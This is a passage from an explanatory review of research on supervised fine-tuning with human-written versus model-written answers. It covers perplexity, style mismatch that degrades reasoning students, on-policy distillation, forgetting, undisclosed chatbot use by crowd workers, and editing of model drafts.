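| ECQA (common sense) | 50.4% | 68.0% | 72.2% | 71.4% |

Across both students and all five tasks, training on model-written answers gave better results than training on human-written ones in 19 of 20 comparisons, though some of Llama's margins were tiny. Human answers still improved Mistral's score on the task they came from, by about 2 points on each mathematics task and 17.6 on common sense, but they could lower scores on other tasks. After training on human explanations of common-sense questions, Mistral's score on school mathematics fell from 41.3 to 25.8 per cent, while GPT-4's explanations of the same questions raised it to 46.2. Llama's score fell from 35.0 to 13.2 per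 cent with the human explanations and rose to 37.9 with GPT-4's.

The extra steps that models write out are evidently not enough to explain why their solutions train a student better than human ones. To test this explanation, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 expand the human solutions into detailed steps. For school mathematics, Mistral scored only 50.6 per cent after training on the expanded solutions, even though they averaged 315 tokens, compared with 180 for GPT-4's own answers.

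Their own explanation is that a model learns better from text that is already familiar to it, and they measured familiarity by perplexity. For an answer of $T$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average SFT loss per token, measured here before training starts. A perplexity of 2.2 means the student gives each token a probability of about 0.45 on (geometric) average, and a perplexity of 5.6 means about 0.18. Training pushes up the score of a target token with probability $p$ in proportion to $1-p$, so a token with probability 0.18 gets a push of 0.82 and one with probability 0.45 gets 0.55. Unfamiliar answers therefore tend to change the model more, and much of that change may have nothing to do with solving the problem.

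Human answers had higher perplexity than model-written ones for both students. To separate wording from content, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their answers, then compared a low-perplexity version of each set with a high-perplexity one. Students trained on the low-perplexity version scored higher in all 12 comparisons. With GPT-4's algebra answers, Mistral scored 30.3 per cent after training on the low-perplexity version and 23.1 per cent after training on the high-perplexity one. But the scores for Claude's low-perplexity sets are identical to those for its original answers, so those comparisons are apparently between originals and paraphrases. Some of the difference could come from mistakes or awkward phrasing that the paraphrasing introduced.

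### Good solutions that teach little

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, went further and trained students on solutions with wrong final answers. They had Google's Gemma 2 27B solve each problem many times, then sorted its solutions by whether the final answer was right. On school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B scored 39 per cent after training on human solutions, 58 per cent after training on Gemma's correct solutions and 59 per cent after training on its incorrect ones. Each training set had only 594 examples, and the researchers report the best test score from each run, which inflates all three results.

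Correctness still matters. In a small sample inspected by hand, six of ten solutions with a wrong answer had only minor problems, while four of ten with a right answer were fundamentally flawed, so checking the final answer had been a poor way to separate sound reasoning from flawed. Gemma was then asked to write thoroughly flawed solutions to harder problems. A small student trained on these scored 8 per cent, compared with 17 per cent when trained on human solutions and 23 per cent on correct model-written ones. When a quarter of the solutions were flawed, it scored 18 per cent, about the same as with the human solutions, which were all correct.

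Having Gemma paraphrase the human solutions raised a 9-billion-parameter student's score from 30 to 37 per cent. Gemma's own correct solutions raised it to 34 per cent. This suggests that the wording of the human solutions, rather than their content, was holding the student back.

People can't easily make their solutions as useful for training as a reasoning model's by imitating how the model reasons. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, asked volunteers who had competed in mathematics to solve 50 difficult problems and record their thinking in detail. After training on these solutions, Qwen2.5-32B solved 5.5 per cent of a set of competition problems. When trained instead on solutions to the same 50 problems from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same family, it solved 19.3 per cent. The volunteers revised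 their solutions three times, adding labelled false starts and simple special cases, but models trained on the revisions scored 5.0, 3.9 and 4.5 per cent.

The human solutions were nearly as long as QwQ's, so length doesn't explain the gap. Du and colleagues noticed that people usually write up a solution after finding it, so they tend to state a conclusion before the steps that led to it, while a model writes the steps in the order it generates them. The comparison favours QwQ somewhat, because it had 512 attempts at each problem and the researchers kept one that reached the right answer. The human solutions did little harm, since the same base model scored 5.4 per cent with worked examples in its prompt and no training.

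Readers' preferences also don't reliably predict which data will train a student best. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), three of four students learned most from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which people rated the hardest to interpret of the four kinds tested. *Quiet-STaR* (2024) points out another limit, which is that human demonstrations offer no clear way to teach a model to solve problems that the annotators can't solve themselves.

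### The same harm from another model's answers

Ren and colleagues suggested that any model's text is fairly familiar to any other model. Results from 2026 show that this can be badly wrong for students that have already had extensive reasoning training.

In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 80,000 GPT-OSS-120B answers to programming questions. GPT-OSS-120B is much stronger at programming, but the student got worse on every programming test. They attribute this to style. The teacher's text contains tokens that solve the problem, such as code and numbers, and tokens that only connect the steps, such as "wait" or "Okay, let's see". Training on both kinds makes the student change how it reasons while it is also learning new solutions.

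Their method, TESSY, has the two models take turns at writing each training answer:

1. The student writes up to 20 tokens, starting with its usual opening.
2. A small classifier finds where the connecting phrase ends, and the program deletes everything after that point.
3. The teacher continues with up to 20 tokens of problem-solving, and a second classifier cuts its text where a connecting phrase begins.
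4. The models alternate until the reasoning is complete, and the student writes the final answer.

To train the classifiers, the researchers had the teacher mark the connecting phrases in 100,000 passages from each model. The teacher still wrote about 78 per cent of the tokens.

| Training answers for Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.35% | 18.75% |
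| All from the teacher | 22.10% | 8.73% |
| Half from the teacher, half from the student | 21.95% | 11.85% |
| Student's own, best of five | 26.06% | 18.32% |
| Student's own, written after seeing the teacher's answer | 19.26% | 14.22% |
| Taking turns (TESSY) | 36.69% | 25.43% |

Training on the teacher's answers lowered the student's scores by 3.25 points on one test and 10.02 on the other, while taking turns raised them by 11.34 (11.25 in the paper's abstract) and 6.68. Mixing whole answers from the two models half and half didn't prevent the loss, which suggests that adding examples of two styles may not be enough to blend them.

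Style may not fully explain the harm. With a limit of 40,000 tokens per answer, the jointly written answers solved more OJBench problems than the teacher's own did. The teacher did better only when it could write up to 64,000 tokens. The student's limit in the test was also 40,000, so a student that learned the teacher's longer reasoning might run out of room. The harm also depended on the student. A larger Qwen model gained slightly from the teacher's answers alone, and so did the base version of Qwen3-8B, which had less of a reasoning style to lose.

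Training data can make a student worse even if it doesn't involve reasoning. In May 2026, researchers fine-tuned a range of students on other models' answers to the Alpaca prompts, which are mostly everyday requests. The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but some scored much lower on two sets of mathematics problems. Removing the few mathematical prompts from the training data made no difference. A weak teacher can't fully explain this, because Qwen students also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are both stronger models.

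The students usually recovered quickly after a little training on chat answers they had written before the damage, again with no mathematics in them. Starting a damaged Qwen student's solution with a few words from the original model also helped. Performance dropped less in models that can reason before answering when the researchers trained them only on answers without reasoning, then switched reasoning back on for the test. These results suggest that the students still had the ability but were using a style in which they reasoned badly.

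Neither project trained on human-written answers, so applying their results to human data is an inference. It's a reasonable one, since human text is also in a style the student doesn't use, and it would explain why short human explanations of common-sense questions hurt Mistral's arithmetic so much. The same results give less reason to avoid human data for some other tasks. Training on a different style left the ability to follow checkable instructions mostly intact, and a refusal or a single tool call needs far less written reasoning than a competition problem.

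### What perplexity doesn't explain

In the May experiments, the perplexity of the teacher's answers was only weakly related to the damage. Lists of three-digit numbers had higher perplexity than the chat answers but did much less harm, because they don't teach the student a new way to set out a proof. Ren and colleagues' paraphrase test mainly measured how well a student learns the task it trains on, while the May experiments measured what it loses on other tasks, which is why the two sets of results seem to conflict.

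Perplexity is also averaged over all tokens, so it can miss a change in the few that guide the reasoning. When Chandra and colleagues had Gemma paraphrase human solutions, perplexity fell only from 4.00 to 3.87, yet the larger student gained seven points. In *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on step-by-step answers about cause and effect benefited more from longer answers than from those with the lowest perplexity. A developer can use perplexity to spot very unfamiliar text, but low perplexity doesn't show that the text is safe to train on.

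The learning rate and the amount of data matter too. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a smaller learning rate, which makes each update smaller, greatly reduces the loss of general ability. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2026) reports little forgetting when instruction-tuned models train on small amounts of data, and mixed effects with larger amounts. Training on a few hundred human-written examples at a low learning rate is therefore much less risky than training on 80,000 answers nine times, as Huang's student did.

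### Training on the student's own answers

If unfamiliar text is the problem, the student can write its own training data. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, 2026) gives a reason to expect this to help. A model forgets more the further its output distribution on the new task moves from the original model's, and training on its own current outputs tends to keep that shift small.

Own-model data does nothing useful without some form of selection. Suppose a model samples answers in proportion to its own probabilities and trains on all of them. The average direction of the first update is

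$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Any particular sample still produces some random movement, and after the first update the stored answers no longer come from quite the same model. This can do harm by itself. The AI company Thinking Machines reported that Qwen3-32B became worse at IFEval after training on its own outputs, and blamed this drift.

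The benefit comes from keeping only some of the answers, for instance the correct ones. A quirk unrelated to correctness remains just as common after this selection. If a student opens 40 per cent of its answers with "Okay, let's see", about 40 per cent of the correct ones will open that way too. The student's blind spots also remain, because it has no correct answers to keep for problems it never solves.

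Having the student rewrite good answers in its own words is meant to fill that gap. Ren and colleagues found that Mistral scored 51.0 per cent on school mathematics after training on its own restatements of human solutions, compared with 43.4 per cent after training on the originals. But only 24 per cent of the restated algebra solutions still had the right answer, so the method lost most of the harder material. Huang and colleagues found that their student got worse when it wrote its reasoning after seeing the teacher's answer. They warn that this can teach shortcuts, since a model that has been given the answer doesn't need to work it out.

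On the common-sense questions, human explanations were clearly better than the student's own correct answers, at 68.0 per cent against 58.6. The questions were multiple choice, and Ren and colleagues found that Mistral had often picked the right option for a bad reason. Human-written answers therefore have the greatest advantage over the student's own when the final answer is easy to guess and a verifier can't check the reasoning.

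On-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores each token of an answer $y$ that the student wrote, often uses this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{on}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)\right]$$

On-policy distillation makes an unfamiliar style less disruptive to the student, but it doesn't remove the teacher's quirks. The loss is zero only when the student's output distribution matches the teacher's, so if the teacher opens 60 per cent of its answers with "Certainly", a student trained for long enough would too.

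It is also slow to add behaviour that the student hardly ever shows. With this loss, the push on a token's score is

$$p\left(\log\frac{q}{p} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for that token. Suppose that, faced with an ambiguous request, the teacher starts a clarifying question half the time and the student once in 1,000 cases. The push is then about 0.007, while ordinary SFT on the teacher's text gives an average push of $q-p$, or about 0.5. A few written examples of clarifying questions, from a person or a teacher, would get the student started much faster.

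Researchers have tried several other ways of combining outside knowledge with the student's own style. *TraceForge* (2026) takes answers from a stronger model and the steps leading to them from a generator trained on reasoning from the student's model family. *Hint Tuning* (2026) found that a student trained on its own reasoning did better than one trained on reasoning from the stronger DeepSeek-R1. A 2026 paper listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that adding ordinary examples written by the student model itself to another model's outputs prevents most of the damage and still instils the intended behaviour, though later training on harmless data can erase that behaviour. The same method might protect a student from the side effects of human-written examples, but the abstract doesn't mention human data.

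These methods all protect the student's way of writing, including any tics it had before training began, so they don't reduce quirks as human-written data is supposed to. If a developer had built that student on an earlier teacher's answers, these methods would preserve the earlier teacher's habits.

### Ordinary faults

Human answers are often short, and a student that learns to skip steps may make more mistakes. The human algebra solutions in Ren's data averaged 162 tokens, half the length of GPT-4's. People also leave out important information. When crowd workers summarised medical abstracts in a 2023 experiment, summaries that a classifier judged human-written kept 31 per cent of the important keywords, compared with 40 per cent for those it judged machine-written.

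Human writers also have verbal habits. If five contractors write 100 answers each, one person's favourite phrase can appear in a fifth of the human set. Spreading the work over more people weakens each habit but makes the answers harder to check. Human writing is also more expensive than synthetic data. Crowd workers in another 2023 experiment received a dollar for a summary of about 100 words, roughly a hundred times the cost of an Alpaca demonstration. Specialists charge far more.

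### Did a person write it?

Workers paid to write examples may submit a chatbot's answers instead. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on summaries from before ChatGPT and on ChatGPT's own, and recorded the workers' keystrokes as a check. They estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the summaries came from a language model, but with only 46 summaries, the true figure could have been anywhere from about 20 to 61 per cent. The classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything, which is some evidence that it works, but five is too few to be sure.

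A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), tested ways to prevent this on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. Estimated use fell from 27.6 per cent with no precautions to 15.9 per cent when the researchers asked workers directly not to use a model and showed the abstract as an image, so that nobody could copy its text. But when workers were asked not to use a model, the summaries that still looked human kept fewer of the important keywords. Workers' own statements were unreliable. Of 31 people identified by strong evidence, such as pasted ChatGPT interface text, only 11 admitted using a model.

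More recent estimates of model use depend heavily on the platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports a privacy survey of 250 participants, run in July and August 2025, whose written answers were checked for signs of model use. The rate was under 10 per cent on Prolific and over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk. Participants on both platforms all had approval ratings above 98 per cent, so a high rating does not guarantee human writing. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin detected no model use in the group they had asked to avoid AI. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the answers worse. They could not confirm who had used a model, and each group had only about 50 people.

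Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers through crowdsourcing. Of these, 44 had noticed model-written text, most often because of its style or because workers finished implausibly fast. More than half of the 44 removed such answers, but six kept them and treated them like any others. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to help fill in the survey.

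These studies cover crowd workers doing short tasks. There seem to be no comparable public measurements for the specialists whom data vendors hire, and no independent account of how vendors check authorship. A buyer can ask for keystrokes, paste events and writing times, the records that worked best in these experiments. Keystrokes aren't conclusive, though, because someone can retype an answer from another screen. Detection software alone is weak evidence, particularly for text that a person and a model wrote together.

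When writers use a model without disclosing it, the real human share of the data falls. If 20 per cent of a mixture is supposedly human-written but a model wrote 40 per cent of those answers, the true share is 12 per cent. The other 8 per cent brings in the habits of a model that the developer didn't choose and can't identify.

Model-written answers mixed into the human data can also hide the teacher's tics. In the earlier example, a phrase occurred 40 times in 10,000 teacher answers and twice in 10,000 human ones, a ratio of 20. If the teacher model had written a third of the "human" answers, the human count would rise to about 15 and the ratio would fall below 3. A developer might then decide that the phrase is normal English and leave it in.

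### Editing a model's draft

Many annotators start from a model's text anyway, so some developers make that the official procedure. Meta, for example, had annotators edit Llama 3's tool-use messages. Editing is usually faster than writing from scratch, and the edited text stays close to the student's own.

The best measurements come from experiments in which another model did the editing. Ren and colleagues had the student answer each question, then told GPT-4 to copy whatever was right and change as little as possible of the rest. For Mistral, average perplexity was 2.47 on the edited answers and 3.81 on answers that GPT-4 wrote itself. Mistral scored 56.2 per cent on school mathematics after training on the edited answers, compared with 59.7 after training on GPT-4's own. On algebra it scored 31.4 and 30.2 per cent respectively, although GPT-4 often failed to correct drafts properly. *Training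 LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) describes a more selective version, in which an editing model repairs only the passage where the student's reasoning first goes wrong and the student continues from there.

A person could do the same job, probably with better judgment about what is wrong. But an editor who corrects mistakes has no reason to remove a tic like opening with "Certainly!", because it isn't a mistake. If 60 per cent of the drafts open that way and the editor removes one in ten of those openings, 54 per cent of the finished answers still have it. Drafts can also influence the editor's judgment, as a model's suggestions apparently did in the labelling experiment described earlier.

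When a person writes and a model edits, the text keeps more of the person's decisions than when a model writes and a person edits, but not necessarily the person's voice. When Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct edit the volunteers' final solutions, the student's score rose from 4.5 per cent to 7.8 or 10.0, depending on the instructions. Both scores were still well below QwQ's 19.3. Velutharambath and colleagues cite evidence that even light editing by a model can change a text's voice and meaning.

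Model drafts edited by people are easier for a student to learn from largely because they keep the model's style, and that style carries the quirks. Most developers would accept those quirks in a long mathematical solution. But if they want human examples to remove a stock apology from refusals, the writers need to start without a draft, or the editing instructions need to tell them to cut the apology.
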